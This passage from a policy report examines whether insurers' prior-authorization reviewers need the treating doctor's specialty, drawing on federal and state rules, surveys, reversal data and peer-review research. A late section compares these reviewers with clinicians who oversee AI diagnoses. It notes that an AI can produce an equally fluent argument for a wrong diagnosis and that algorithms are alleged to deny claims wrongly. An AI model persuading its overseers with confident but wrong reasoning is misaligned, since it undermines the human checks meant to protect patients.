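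Supporters of matching also worried about the quality of decisions. One argued that patients are less safe when reviewers lack the relevant specialist's knowledge and training. Several reported that doctors on peer-to-peer calls often spoke with reviewers who had no applicable expertise but were responsible for the decision.

Insurers replied that matching a reviewer's specialty to every case would be expensive and slow. Plans said that they could not employ someone from every specialty and sometimes relied on qualified generalists. One commenter wrote that most plans have no dentists on staff, though many offer dental benefits. Others warned of higher premiums, reduced benefits and delays for patients while a plan searched for a suitable reviewer. One commenter, who opposed the whole proposal, feared that demand for reviewers would draw more clinicians away from hospitals and medical practices.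 Another reported that specialist peer-to-peer review brought only marginal benefit in common cases.

Another objection concerned conflicts of interest. Small and medium-sized plans may serve areas where there are only one or two specialists of a given type, or where all of them belong to one practice. If a plan had to use these specialists, they would be reviewing care in which they had a financial stake.

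Medicare Advantage reviewers don't have to be local, which weakens the objection. CMS accepts a license from any state and turned down a request to require one from the state where the patient is treated. A small plan in Montana could hire a neonatologist in Florida to read records and talk by phone. The conflict is real only where a field is tiny nationwide, as with treatments that only a few teaching hospitals provide. Cost is a better argument, since a small plan may see too few cases in a specialty to justify paying a specialist to be available.

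CMS sided mostly with the insurers. Under its regulation, the reviewer "need not, in all cases" share the treating clinician's specialty or subspecialty. Besides flexibility, CMS mainly argued that clinicians' training and knowledge overlap enough for others to decide appropriately, and that long use of the standard in appeals had shown that it protected patients adequately. The second argument is weak because a standard can last for years without working well, and CMS did not compare the decisions of reviewers who shared the clinician's specialty with those of reviewers who didn't. CMS did promise to monitor the rule and consider a more specific one later.

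### Who checks the reviewer?

Under the 2023 rule, the plan decides case by case who has the right expertise. CMS agreed with a commenter that it should judge these choices by whether they are reasonable. Before refusing a request for several services, a plan must consider the expertise needed for each, though one reviewer may be enough if the services treat the same condition.

Commenters suggested ways for outsiders to check the plan's choice of reviewer, such as an annual list of the specialties that would review each service, or a statement of the reviewer's qualifications in every denial notice. A stronger proposal would have made the plan pay whenever the reviewer lacked the required expertise. CMS adopted none of these. It expected plans to keep relevant documents in their case files and said it was assessing how to enforce the rule, possibly by tracking how often an independent reviewer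 reversed a plan's denials. Patients could still appeal or file a complaint. But an appeal mainly tests whether the denial was right, and a patient who never learns the reviewer's background will struggle to complain about it.

Two other proposals dealt with shortages of specialist reviewers. One commenter said plans should hire the necessary specialists before introducing a review requirement, and suspend the requirement if they could not. Others proposed that a plan without a reviewer from the same specialty should defer to the treating physician unless the patient's record directly contradicted the request.

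That second proposal would have compensated for a reviewer's missing expertise by narrowing the reviewer's power. None of the rules for auditors, Medicare's contractors or appeal judges does this. In K's case, a doctor who knew little about newborns would have checked whether the ultrasound report showed pulmonary hypertension and, if it did, approved payment without having to weigh the research on nitric oxide. Checking a report for a contradiction takes much less knowledge than judging a treatment. But in fields where a plan had no specialist, it would have ended up paying for almost anything, including treatments a specialist would have refused. CMS did not adopt the proposal. It answered that nothing in its rule removed the need for an individual review of medical necessity.

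Commenters also asked whether the rule covered peer-to-peer calls. CMS said that a call during the plan's review of a request is part of the decision, so the same expertise standard applies. CMS's reasoning does not clearly extend to calls made after a denial.

Plans now have less time to find a suitable person. In 2023 they had up to 14 days to decide a standard request and normally 72 hours for an urgent one. Since January 2026, the deadline for standard requests that need prior authorization has been seven days, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements Applicable to Certain Integrated Dual Eligible Special Needs Plans*, while the urgent deadline is still 72 hours. The same regulations require each plan to employ a medical director who is responsible for the clinical accuracy of its decisions on medical necessity. The director must be a licensed physician, but no single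 physician can be an expert in every field that the plan's reviewers cover.

### How the states differ

Several states require the reviewer's expertise to match the case more closely on appeal than for the first denial. The NAIC reports that in North Dakota, a physician or pharmacist may issue a first denial if they have experience treating patients with the condition. An appeal must go to a physician who has practiced in the same or a similar specialty for at least five consecutive years. New Jersey lets a physician with a state license issue the first denial under a medical director. On appeal, the physician must be board-certified in a relevant specialty or have had experience with the condition in the past five years.

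This arrangement saves specialists' time for disputed cases, but a patient who doesn't appeal never gets the better-qualified reviewer. An appeal may take weeks, a delay that mattered greatly to Debra Patt's patient with breast cancer.

The District of Columbia requires matching expertise from the initial review. Under the D.C. Code, only a physician may deny care, and that physician must have the same specialty as doctors who typically manage the condition or provide the service, or a similar one. The relevant section does not specify how similar the specialties must be. For a child's care, the reviewer must also have a pediatric specialty and, on appeal, must have practiced it for at least five years. Every appeal reviewer must have experience providing the service. Insurers may not pay reviewers according to how many requests they deny, and the doctor who hears an appeal cannot be a subordinate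 of the one who issued the denial.

The Montana Legislature passed two bills on reviewers in 2025, *SB 446* and *HB 398*. The stricter one, SB 446, would have allowed only a physician whose specialty focused on the patient's condition to issue a first denial. An appeal would have gone to a physician who had experience treating the condition and was from the same specialty as those who typically manage it. But SB 446 made these sections void if HB 398 became law, which it did.

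Montana's HB 398 requirements took effect on January 1, 2026, and appear in *Qualifications of individuals making or reviewing adverse determinations* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025). Only a physician may deny a physician's request, but a physical therapist may deny a request from another physical therapist. Whoever issues the denial must have experience treating and managing patients with the condition or refer the case to a physician with the necessary knowledge. An appeal goes to a physician whose specialty focuses on diagnosing and treating the condition.

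The drafting is unclear, however, because the sentence that sets the specialty requirement for appeals also applies to "a physician making an adverse determination". Read literally, it requires a physician to have the right specialty even for a first denial, and lets only other professionals rely on experience alone. An insurer would no doubt prefer to read it as a rule about appeals. The difference matters for babies like K, because a general pediatrician who has helped care for premature infants has relevant experience but not a specialty focused on them.

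SB 446's section on prescription drugs survived. Under it, an insurer's decision to refuse a drug during prior authorization must come from a physician whose specialty focuses on the condition the drug would treat. An approval does not require a physician.

In Oklahoma, a reviewer from the same or a similar specialty may review an appeal (*Okla. Stat. tit. 36 § 6570.4*). A reviewer from another specialty also qualifies if their training and experience include treating both the condition and the complications that the procedure may cause, and are sufficient to decide whether the procedure is necessary.

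The first two conditions are easy to test by asking reviewers about their patients. A cardiologist who has cared for people before and after heart surgery could meet both without having operated. This resembles Collins and Evans's idea that a person can learn to judge work they cannot do, but Collins relied on conversation, while Oklahoma requires contact with patients. The third condition is circular, because a reviewer qualifies to judge necessity by having enough training to judge necessity.

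States also handle a shortage of matched reviewers differently. In Michigan, a physician from a similar specialty may step in, with the same power to deny. Pennsylvania, according to the NAIC, lets a reviewer without the right background decide after consulting someone who has it. In Texas, any physician with a state license may review a request, but the treating provider then has ten days to ask for a reviewer in the same or a similar specialty, who must finish within 15 days. The Texas rule leaves it to the doctor's office to ask, but it directs specialists to the cases where the treating doctor thinks their knowledge would change the result.

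Existing California law lets a licensed physician or other professional refuse care on an insurer's behalf if they are "competent to evaluate specific clinical issues". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 510* (2025) would have let the treating doctor insist on an appeal reviewer from the same specialty or a similar one. In the version of April 10, 2025, the insurer had two business days to provide the review, or at most 24 hours if the patient faced an imminent and serious threat. If the insurer missed the deadline, even because it lacked a suitable reviewer, the treatment would have counted as approved.

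Under the California Legislature's *AB 510*, an insurer that could not find a qualified reviewer in time would have lost the power to deny coverage, much as an audit firm without a qualified reviewer cannot issue its report. A later version of the bill provided the right to a qualified reviewer in peer-to-peer review instead of in appeals.

The bill never reached a vote of the full Assembly. LegiScan's *CA AB510* (2025) records that the health committee approved it 13 to 0 in April 2025. The appropriations committee, which reviews the cost of bills, held it back in May, and it died on January 31, 2026. The legislature had been more willing to regulate AI, and in 2024 it passed the California Legislature's *SB 1120* (2024), which covers the use of AI in utilization review.

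### A model for the states, and the plans it leaves out

In November 2025, the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an organization of state lawmakers, adopted the *Prior Authorization Reform Model Act* (2025) as a template for state laws. When a physician's request leads to an appeal, the act requires another physician to hear it. That physician must be board-certified in the specialty that typically manages the condition, and certification in a similar specialty does not qualify.

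The District's law requires appeal reviewers to have provided the service, whereas NCOIL's model accepts "training, knowledge, or experience", so a certified neonatologist who had read about inhaled nitric oxide but never used it could qualify. Under the model, reviewers must consider evidence including the medical records they receive, the plan's guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. In K's case, a reviewer would have had to consider the ultrasound report, if the hospital had sent it, and the research on premature babies with pulmonary hypertension.

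The model sets no general qualifications for the person who issues a first denial. For urgent requests, insurers must let the treating clinician consult a physician "of the same specialty." An ordinary request may have to be denied before a specialist considers it.

Even if every state adopted the model, it would leave out many American workers. Large employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurance company only to run the plan. A federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), largely keeps states from regulating these self-insured plans, and NCOIL's model exempts them.

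The Labor Department's claims regulation under ERISA applies instead, and it sets no standard of medical expertise for a first denial. If the denial rested on a medical judgment and the patient appeals, whoever decides the appeal must consult a health professional with appropriate training and experience in the field. That professional cannot be someone the plan consulted about the original denial, or that person's subordinate. The person deciding the appeal also cannot defer to the original denial.

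Under the consultation rule, the person who makes the final decision need not be a clinician and must consult a medical expert but need not follow the expert's advice. If K's parents had coverage through a self-insured employer, a benefits official could uphold the denial even after a neonatologist had advised paying. The family could at least find out who gave the advice, because the regulation requires plans to provide for identifying the medical experts they consulted, whether or not they relied on the advice. CMS rejected a similar disclosure for Medicare Advantage when commenters asked that denial notices include the reviewer's qualifications.

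## What happens when the insurer's reviewer comes from another field?

Many insurance rules let a doctor from one field refuse treatment that a doctor from another field ordered, and doctors say this happens all the time. It is harder to establish whether this makes the decisions worse, because no published study seems to have compared how reviewers from the ordering doctor's field and reviewers from other fields decide the same requests. Insurers reverse a large share of the denials that patients and doctors contest, and doctors' organizations often cite these reversals as evidence that the first reviewer did not understand the case. Some reversals surely have that cause, but insurers also reverse denials for reasons unrelated to expertise.

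### How often do the fields differ?

Fairchild and colleagues surveyed all 127 members of a national association of academic neonatology division heads, and 60 replied. Of those, 41 (68 percent) complained that the insurer's "peer" was not a neonatologist, and 27 (45 percent) had trouble with insurers refusing to pay for inhaled nitric oxide for premature babies like K. Only 14 (23 percent) said the calls rarely led to payment. The researchers suggest that doctors may see the calls as a waste of time because an insurer that pays after a call could have paid without one.

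These percentages count division heads, not calls. A division head who had argued with one general pediatrician and ten neonatologists could have given the same answer as one who had never reached a neonatologist. More than half of the division heads did not reply, and those most annoyed by the calls had the most reason to reply. Several who reported no problem with calls explained that their hospital simply wrote off the money, so a hospital can have many denials and few arguments about them.

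Doctors in general think less highly of the people they speak to. The AMA surveyed 1,000 practicing physicians in December 2025 (Medical Economics, 2026). Among those who take part in peer-to-peer calls, 16 percent said the insurer's representative often or always had the appropriate qualifications. The figure was the same in the AMA's 2024 survey. *Just 15% of doctors say prior auth "peers" deserve that title* (Henry, 2024) reports a figure of 15 percent from an earlier survey, in which more than a third of the doctors said the representative rarely or never had the necessary expertise. In June 2025, about 60 insurers pledged that a licensed and qualified clinician would review every denial on medical grounds. By December, 24 percent of physicians said this was consistently happening.

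The AMA's question leaves each doctor to decide what "appropriate" means, and a doctor who has just lost an argument with a reviewer is a poor judge of that reviewer's qualifications. The American Society for Radiation Oncology, which represents doctors who treat cancer with radiation, asked a more factual question. In the survey that ASTRO (2024) describes, 754 radiation oncologists reported that other radiation oncologists conducted 66 percent of their peer-to-peer calls. Only 16 percent of those invited took part, but 66 percent is still much higher than the AMA's figure, which is also 16 percent. Radiation oncology may be unusual, since its doctors need prior authorization more than those in any other specialty and insurers therefore have more reason to hire reviewers from the field. A call can also be useless even when the reviewer shares the caller's specialty, because the reviewer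 may lack the authority to make a decision. This was one of the respondents' main complaints.

### What happened on the calls

The clearest example of mismatched reviewers comes from one outpatient orthopedic clinic, where researchers spent ten months following patients whose insurers had refused a CT or MRI scan. Hackensack Meridian Health's *Study Finds Nearly All Peer-to-Peer Reviews for CT and MRI Prior Authorization* (2024) reports that insurers issued 62 denials and withdrew one before any peer-to-peer call took place. After calls on the other 61, they approved 58 scans, or 95 percent. Every reviewer was a physician, but none of those with a known specialty was an orthopedic surgeon.

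The median wait from the clinic visit to the call was nine days, and patients with approved scans had their imaging appointment a median of 13.5 days after the visit. Of the 51 patients who were scanned, 38 had the condition the surgeon suspected. The other 13 scans may still have helped, because ruling out a torn ligament can be as useful as finding one.

The study does not establish that doctors who were not surgeons wrongly refused 58 scans. The doctor on the phone may not be the person who issued the denial, so we can infer little from that doctor's specialty about why the insurer refused. None of the known reviewers was an orthopedic surgeon, and a surgeon reading the same thin file might have refused just as often. The reviewers approved nearly everything once a specialist explained it. They could perhaps recognize a good reason for a scan without being able to operate on the knee,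 as Collins and Evans would expect of someone with interactional expertise. A less flattering explanation is that a reviewer who knows little orthopedics has no basis for resisting an orthopedic surgeon.

Calls about cancer treatment were less one-sided. Shin, Chino and colleagues (2024), in *Insurance Denials and Patient Treatment in a Large Academic Radiation Oncology Center*, examined 206 denials of radiation treatment at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, out of 15,693 cases over about 13 months. The treating doctor took part in a call in 169 of them. The insurer authorized the treatment after the call alone in 67 cases, or 40 percent. In another 38 it refused on the call but approved the treatment on a second appeal, and in 31 it agreed after the doctors made the changes it had requested. Another 14 were approved in other ways, mostly after the doctors submitted a comparison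 of treatment plans. The insurer never authorized the other 19, but the hospital treated 17 of those patients anyway.

Insurers sometimes asked for substantial changes. In 21 of the 206 cases the patient received a lower dose, with a median cut of 24 gray from a median planned dose of 60 gray. Both figures are adjusted for how doctors divide the treatment into sessions. Shin and colleagues cite research linking lower doses to poorer tumor control.

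They also compared the requests with national cancer guidelines, and by their counts at least 75 of the 206 fell outside them. Most of these were for patients whose cancer had spread widely, and the doctors usually wanted a precise, high-dose technique that the guidelines did not recommend for such patients. The requests may still have been justified, because some patients were in clinical trials, and Shin and colleagues point to a newer trial in which one such technique relieved pain from spinal tumors better than standard radiation. But a radiation oncologist who knew the guidelines well could have refused many of them. Shin and colleagues do not break down the results by the reviewers' specialties, so we can't tell whether such reviewers were harder to persuade.

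*Patterns of Unnecessary Insurer Prior Authorization Denials* (2023) covers scans that cancer surgeons ordered at one hospital. Insurers denied 55 of the 419 scans that needed authorization and reversed 32 of those denials (58 percent) after calls that averaged 33.5 minutes. The study defines every reversed denial as "unnecessary," which builds its conclusion into its terms. If a surgeon mentioned a symptom on the call that was missing from the file, the denial was avoidable, but the reviewer had not misjudged the file.

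### The national figures

Since 2026, a federal regulation has required many insurers to publish their denial rates. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, compiles the first year of figures, for 2025, from 14 large insurers. It covers Medicare Advantage, private plans that run Medicaid (the public program for people with low incomes), and plans that individuals buy on the federal marketplace. Insurers rejected between 12 and 18 percent of standard requests. Patients and doctors rarely appealed, but when they did, insurers reversed between 43 and 67 percent of the denials.

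In *Variation in medical claim denials*, Weinreb and Landon (2026) studied bills instead of requests, using 234 million claims from 2019. They calculated how much insurers eventually paid of what they had first refused, whether or not anyone had contested the refusal. KFF's percentages count only appealed denials, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) audits federal health programs. Its report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities, where patients receive nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. According to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026), 19 companies denied 12 percent of requests in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18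 percent of those denials, and the companies reversed 95 percent of the denials that were appealed. A companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two kinds of more intensive care. Henry summarizes both reports in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*.

| Source and year of data | Care | Initially denied | Reversed | Reversed as a share of |
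|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, 2025 | Medicare Advantage, standard requests | 12% | 67% | Appealed denials |
| KFF, 2025 | Medicaid private plans, standard requests | 14% | 47% | Appealed denials |
| KFF, 2025 | Federal marketplace, standard requests | 18% | 43% | Appealed denials |
| PALTmed, June 2024 | Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities | 12% | 95% | Appealed denials |
| Henry, June 2024 | Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation | Varies by company | 43% | Appealed denials |
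| Henry, June 2024 | Medicare Advantage, long-term acute care hospitals | Varies by company | 36% | Appealed denials |
| Weinreb and Landon, 2019 | Medicare Advantage, inpatient bills | 20.0% | 58.5% | All denials |
| Weinreb and Landon, 2019 | Commercial insurance, inpatient bills | 14.9% | 72.8% | All denials |
| Weinreb and Landon, 2019 | Medicaid private plans, inpatient bills | 14.4% | 65.1% | All denials |

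Companies in the same market handle requests and appeals very differently. In Medicare Advantage, Centene reversed more than 90 percent of appealed denials, while Kaiser Permanente reversed 40 percent. On the marketplace, Health Care Service Corporation reversed 16 percent. CVS Health denied 80 percent of requests for long-term acute care hospitals, according to Henry. All the Medicare Advantage companies work under the same federal rule on reviewers' expertise, so the rule alone cannot explain the differences among them.

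The bills in Weinreb and Landon's study are further removed from medical judgment. Weinreb and Landon count any resubmission as an appeal, so a hospital clerk who corrects a billing code and resubmits the claim can produce a successful "appeal" without any doctor reconsidering it. The data measure how often insurers eventually pay, but because they omit the reasons for denial, they can't be used to measure how often a reviewer misunderstood the medicine.

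### Why reversals say little about reviewers' expertise

Insurers evidently can reverse most denials even when their reviewers often share the doctor's specialty. Radiation oncologists said that two thirds of their calls were with colleagues from the same specialty, yet they estimated that insurers eventually reversed 73 percent of denials. If mismatched expertise caused most reversals, insurers should reverse fewer denials in a field where reviewers usually match. In an earlier survey, ASTRO's *Prior authorization obstacles unnecessarily delay*, 44 percent said that their reviewers typically weren't radiation oncologists, and 62 percent said that insurers reversed most of their denials. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't establish a trend.

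Doctors mostly fight the denials they expect to overturn. In RACmonitor's *Are Peer-To-Peers Worth It?*, Daniel Zirkman, who handles insurance disputes for a hospital in North Carolina, says he did not contest some denials because he agreed that the patient had not needed inpatient care. A hospital that followed his example perfectly would win every appeal, and we could learn nothing from its record about the denials it had accepted.

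A random sample avoids this problem. In an earlier investigation, HHS OIG randomly sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage companies had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts checked the files, and physicians read the medical records in some of the cases. HHS OIG estimated that 13 percent of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the reversal rates in the table, and selection would produce a gap of about that size. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, of which 130 are wrong. Doctors appeal 120 of the wrong denials and 40 of the correct ones, and the insurer reverses only the wrong ones. It reverses 75 percent of the appealed denials, although 87 percent of all its denials were correct.

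Nobody knows whether the unchallenged denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities were right. Out of 1,000 denials, patients and providers would appeal about 180 and win 171. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every other denial was sound, 17 percent of the denials were wrong. If all the unchallenged denials were mistakes too, 99 percent were wrong. The inspector general reasonably worries about the patients who never appealed, but the 95 percent success rate on appeal doesn't show how many of them should have been admitted.

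A reviewer may also change a decision because of new information. In FPM's *Prior Authorization* (2024), reviewers of imaging requests explain that they sometimes can't tell from a doctor's notes whether a scan qualifies, so they ask for a call. They add that office staff can make the call instead of the doctor. If someone who isn't a doctor can make it, the reviewer probably needs a missing fact rather than an explanation of the specialty.

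Changing how a hospital submits its requests can prevent denials even if the reviewers stay the same. *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience* compares 2,403 radiation oncology cases that doctors submitted through a new automated tool with 4,148 earlier ones. Insurers initially denied 7.6 percent of the earlier requests but only 2.6 percent of those submitted through the tool. The doctors' use of the major types of treatment did not change significantly. Insurers' policies could have eased between the two periods, but the comparison still suggests that many denials had depended on how doctors presented the case.

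Written criteria can produce wrong denials too. HHS OIG found that Medicare Advantage companies often applied requirements that Medicare did not have, such as an x-ray before a more advanced scan. A reviewer who had to enforce that requirement would have refused the scan whether they were an orthopedic surgeon or a psychiatrist.

Finally, an insurer may give in because fighting costs more than paying. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer, which does not happen in the other two markets KFF studied. KFF cites the inspector general's suggestion that the automatic review encourages plans to look harder at their denials on the first appeal, and it may help explain why Medicare Advantage has the highest reversal rate. That rate would be the same whether plans were correcting errors they would otherwise have left standing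 or abandoning denials they might have defended successfully.

The same explanation fits the three kinds of care after a hospital stay. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, traditional Medicare paid an average of about $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for a long-term acute care hospital. Medicare Advantage companies reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials for nursing facilities, 43 percent for inpatient rehabilitation and 36 percent for long-term hospitals, so they reversed denials most often where the stay cost least. Three kinds of care are too few to prove the explanation, and the requests for the most expensive hospitals may have been weaker. But it would be odd if the companies had assigned their least suitable reviewers to nursing facilities,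 where the medical question is usually simpler.

Knowing the reviewer can also help a caller. Insurers often assign the same few doctors to a region, and many hospital doctors who specialize in these disputes told RACmonitor that knowing them was invaluable for getting denials reversed. Some hospitals now have their dispute specialists make the calls instead of the treating doctors. The caller and the reviewer may then both come from outside the treating doctor's field, and neither has met the patient.

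To find out what expertise contributes, researchers could give the same set of files to reviewers from the treating doctor's field and to reviewers from other fields, under the same criteria and the same deadline. A panel would then judge each decision without knowing who made it. The researchers would need files from both approved and denied requests, because otherwise they could measure only one kind of mistake. Insurers hold the files and have little to gain from publishing such a comparison, which may be why none exists.

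### Specialists who had to sign their names

A study from Taiwan comes closer to an experiment than any of the American ones, but it measures the effect of accountability instead of expertise. Taiwan's compulsory national health insurance checks a small share of the claims from hospitals and clinics. Practicing doctors read the records and strike out the orders they consider medically unnecessary, and the insurer deducts the cost. These reviewers used to be anonymous. In October 2016, six medical societies, including those for psychiatry, ophthalmology and urology, joined a program in which reviewers who made a deduction had to disclose their names to the hospital or clinic.

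Wang, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Removing anonymity protection and utilization review decisions*, took 1,457 cases that anonymous reviewers had decided in 2016 and mixed them into the usual work of 58 reviewers who now had to sign their decisions. These reviewers did not know about the study, and both groups came from the same six specialties. The anonymous reviewers had made deductions in 34 percent of the cases, compared with 14 percent for the reviewers who signed. The rate fell from 28 to 4 percent in neurology and from 30 to 21 percent in urology.

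Other senior doctors, who didn't know the reviewers' identities, then assessed both decisions in 695 of the cases. The counts below are calculated from the study's percentages.

| Assessment of the decision | Anonymous reviewers | Reviewers who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 77 | 18 |
| Too lenient | 28 | 89 |
| Appropriate | 590 | 588 |

The total number of bad decisions barely changed, but the specialists' mistakes shifted from mostly refusing too much to mostly approving too much. In this report's terms, they made far fewer false overrides and missed far more errors. More experience did not reliably make reviewers less likely to be too lenient. Those with 20 years of practice or less were more likely to be too lenient than those with at least 30 years when the researchers counted cases, but less likely when the researchers counted individual orders.

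Besides changing who signed the decisions, the program required a second reviewer to agree before a deduction took effect. Wang and colleagues counted only the first reviewer's decision, but someone who expects a colleague to check a refusal may refuse less often. The reviewers had also volunteered, and no other specialty society was willing to join. An internal study by the insurer found that doctors feared peer pressure, public criticism and offending senior physicians. Knowing the field well probably makes these fears worse, because the reviewer is more likely to know the doctor being reviewed.

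Reviewers who sign their decisions are therefore more careful to avoid what their readers might resent. In Taiwan the readers were doctors who wanted to be paid, so reviewers became lenient. An American insurer's reviewer answers to an employer that saves money when treatment is refused. If the treating doctor also learned the reviewer's name, the two pressures might partly cancel out. Fewer patients like K would then have their treatment refused, but the insurer would probably also pay for more unnecessary care.

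### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Like the insurer's doctor, a doctor who checks an AI system's proposed diagnosis has not examined the patient and relies on a record that someone or something else produced. The doctors who oversaw Google's g-AMIE had a complete record of its conversation with each patient, whereas an insurance reviewer may have only a form and a few pages of notes.

Both may also have to work fast. KFF reports that Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, or roughly 145,000 a day, and that the median standard request in 2025 took about a day. No insurer could assign a matched specialist to every decision, and an AI system in wide use could make far more judgments than that. Both kinds of organization will be tempted to rely on written criteria, which make decisions faster and more consistent. But a specialist can't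 correct a bad criterion, such as the needless x-ray requirement, without permission to depart from it.

Insurers' reviewers are also beginning to oversee AI. Medicare is testing AI tools for prior authorization in its traditional program, where such review has been rare, and KFF attributes insurers' quick responses partly to automation. Weinreb and Landon mention class actions that accuse national insurers of using algorithms to wrongly deny claims. When software recommends a denial, a company doctor who approves it is both overseeing the software and overruling the treating doctor. A reviewer with automation bias would be more likely to accept the software's recommendation, and so would issue more denials.

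The financial incentives usually differ, however. An insurer saves money when its reviewer overrides the treating doctor. A clinic that uses AI to save its doctors' time loses some of that saving whenever an overseer stops to investigate an output, and more if the overseer rewrites it. An insurance reviewer who lacks the relevant expertise could therefore refuse treatment when unsure, while an AI overseer who lacks it could let the machine's answer stand. Nearly all the American evidence concerns wrongful refusals, so it offers little help in predicting how often an overseer from the wrong field would miss an AI system's mistake.

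An AI system also defends its judgment differently from a treating doctor. K's neonatologist had seen the baby improve on nitric oxide, could supply an ultrasound report the insurer lacked, and had a professional reputation to protect. An AI system can generate an argument for its diagnosis on request, but it usually has no information about the patient beyond what the overseer can already read, and it may produce an equally fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. An overseer who changes their mind after reading that argument may be responding to its fluency. The orthopedic reviewers who approved 58 of 61 scans may also have given in to confident speakers, but those speakers had examined the patients.

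The absence of an opponent matters most when the overseer overrides a correct output. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses treatment usually learns of the refusal, and someone has a reason to complain. But when a doctor wrongly rewrites a correct AI diagnosis, the patient receives the doctor's version and may never learn that there was another. No one appeals, so the clinic doesn't have even the reversal rate that insurers have, which can be misleading. It could do what HHS OIG did with denials and have qualified people recheck a random sample of overridden outputs. The sample should also include accepted outputs, because patients who receive a plausible but wrong AI diagnosis have little reason to complain either.

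## Are reviewers from the same field more accurate?

Insurers' records don't settle whether reviewers from the same field are more accurate, but there is better evidence on grant committees, radiologists and antitrust judges. Researchers can measure how close these reviewers' knowledge is to the subject, and can often compare their decisions with later events, such as a patient's surgery or a losing party's appeal.

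### How Li tells knowledge from favoritism

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, relies on committees of working scientists to score grant applications. If a committee funds more of the research its members know best, they may be biased toward it, or they may be better at recognizing good work in their own area. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, the economist Danielle Li (2017) found both, and concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

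An earlier draft, Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), explains the method at length, though its figures may differ a little from the published ones. It covers 93,558 applications for the R01, the NIH's main research grant, from 1992 to 2005. About a quarter won funding. Li used four steps.

1. **Measure closeness.** A reviewer counts as close to an applicant if the reviewer cited the applicant's work in the five years before the meeting.
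2. **Measure quality, even for rejected applications.** R01 applicants often apply with research that is nearly finished, so they tend to publish it whether or not the NIH pays. Li matched the title of each application to the applicant's papers on the same topic, took those that appeared within a year of the review, and counted their later citations. Grant money would have arrived too late to produce most of these papers.
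3. **Find applicants who differ in closeness but not in merit.** Reviewers cite good scientists more often, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness with merit. Li used the fact that each committee has permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary ones. The two groups have similar publication records, but permanent members do more of the initial reviews and have more influence. She compared applicants at the same meeting whom equal numbers of reviewers had cited, but different numbers of permanent members.
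4. **Separate the two effects.** If close permanent members improve the chances of strong and weak applications alike, Li calls that bias. If they make the committee more responsive to quality, she calls it expertise.

In simplified form, she estimated this equation:

chance of funding = *a* + *b* × (number of close permanent members) + *c* × (quality) + *d* × (quality, if any permanent member is close) + controls

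The controls include the total number of close reviewers and the applicant's record. The coefficient *b* measures bias and *d* measures expertise.

Each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 0.5 percentage points through bias alone, compared with an average chance of 21.4 percent. That is about as much as 73 extra citations would raise it. An extra 100 future citations raised the chance by 0.67 percentage points for applicants without a close permanent member and by 1.09 points for those with one, so the committee responded over 50 percent more strongly to quality when it had such a member.

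Li estimated the net effect by simulating the decisions committees would have made if they had treated applicants with close permanent members like everyone else. In the simulation, about 2,500 applications changed status, and the funded research produced 2 to 3 percent fewer citations and publications. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss in the published version at around 3 percent. Close reviewers therefore slightly improved the NIH's choices on balance.

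Li's theoretical model explains why a committee can gain from biased advice. Suppose a committee should fund projects worth at least 70 points, and a reviewer secretly adds 5 points to any project in their own field. The committee will wrongly fund some projects worth between 65 and 70, but the reviewer still helps it reject those worth 40. A reviewer from another field adds no points but may mistake a project worth 40 for one worth 75. As the bias grows, the committee funds more undeserving projects, until it would do better to ignore the reviewer.

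Li also compared applications that the same scientist had submitted to different meetings. Among these, an application's quality made almost no difference to whether it was funded unless at least one reviewer was close to the applicant. This is stronger evidence for the value of expertise than the small overall gain, although a scientist's proposals may have varied in ways that Li's controls missed.

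Two features of the study limit how far a rule-writer can rely on it. First, even the reviewers who had never cited an applicant were biomedical scientists on a committee devoted to a particular theme, so Li measured the advantage of a very close match over a fairly close one. This is more like comparing a neonatologist with a pediatrician than with a psychiatrist. Second, citations measure what other scientists find useful. If a whole field overrates a topic, close reviewers will fund it and their colleagues will cite it, so the shared mistake will look like good judgment.

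Favoritism can also occur without any visible gain in quality. Huang (2022) found that applicants to the National Natural Science Foundation of China, one of the world's largest science funders, were more likely to win grants if they had connections to panel members. Closer connections helped more, even though the connected researchers had lower-quality publications than the others. A rule that asks only for a reviewer "from the field" may select someone who knows the research or someone who just knows the applicant.

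### When closer reviewers are harsher

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) found the opposite bias in an experiment at an American medical school. In it, 142 accomplished researchers judged 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease. Some had published on the disease, some had only written papers with people who had, and some had no link to it. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them or who else was scoring.

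A librarian labeled every proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues compared these with the keywords on each evaluator's own papers. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals that more closely matched their own work. Scores from the most distant evaluators were 1.1 points higher than those from the closest, or 0.86 points higher after adjusting for each evaluator's general strictness. If the school funded everything that scored 7 or more, a proposal that got 7.5 from the most distant evaluator would be expected to get about 6.6 from the closest one and would not be funded.

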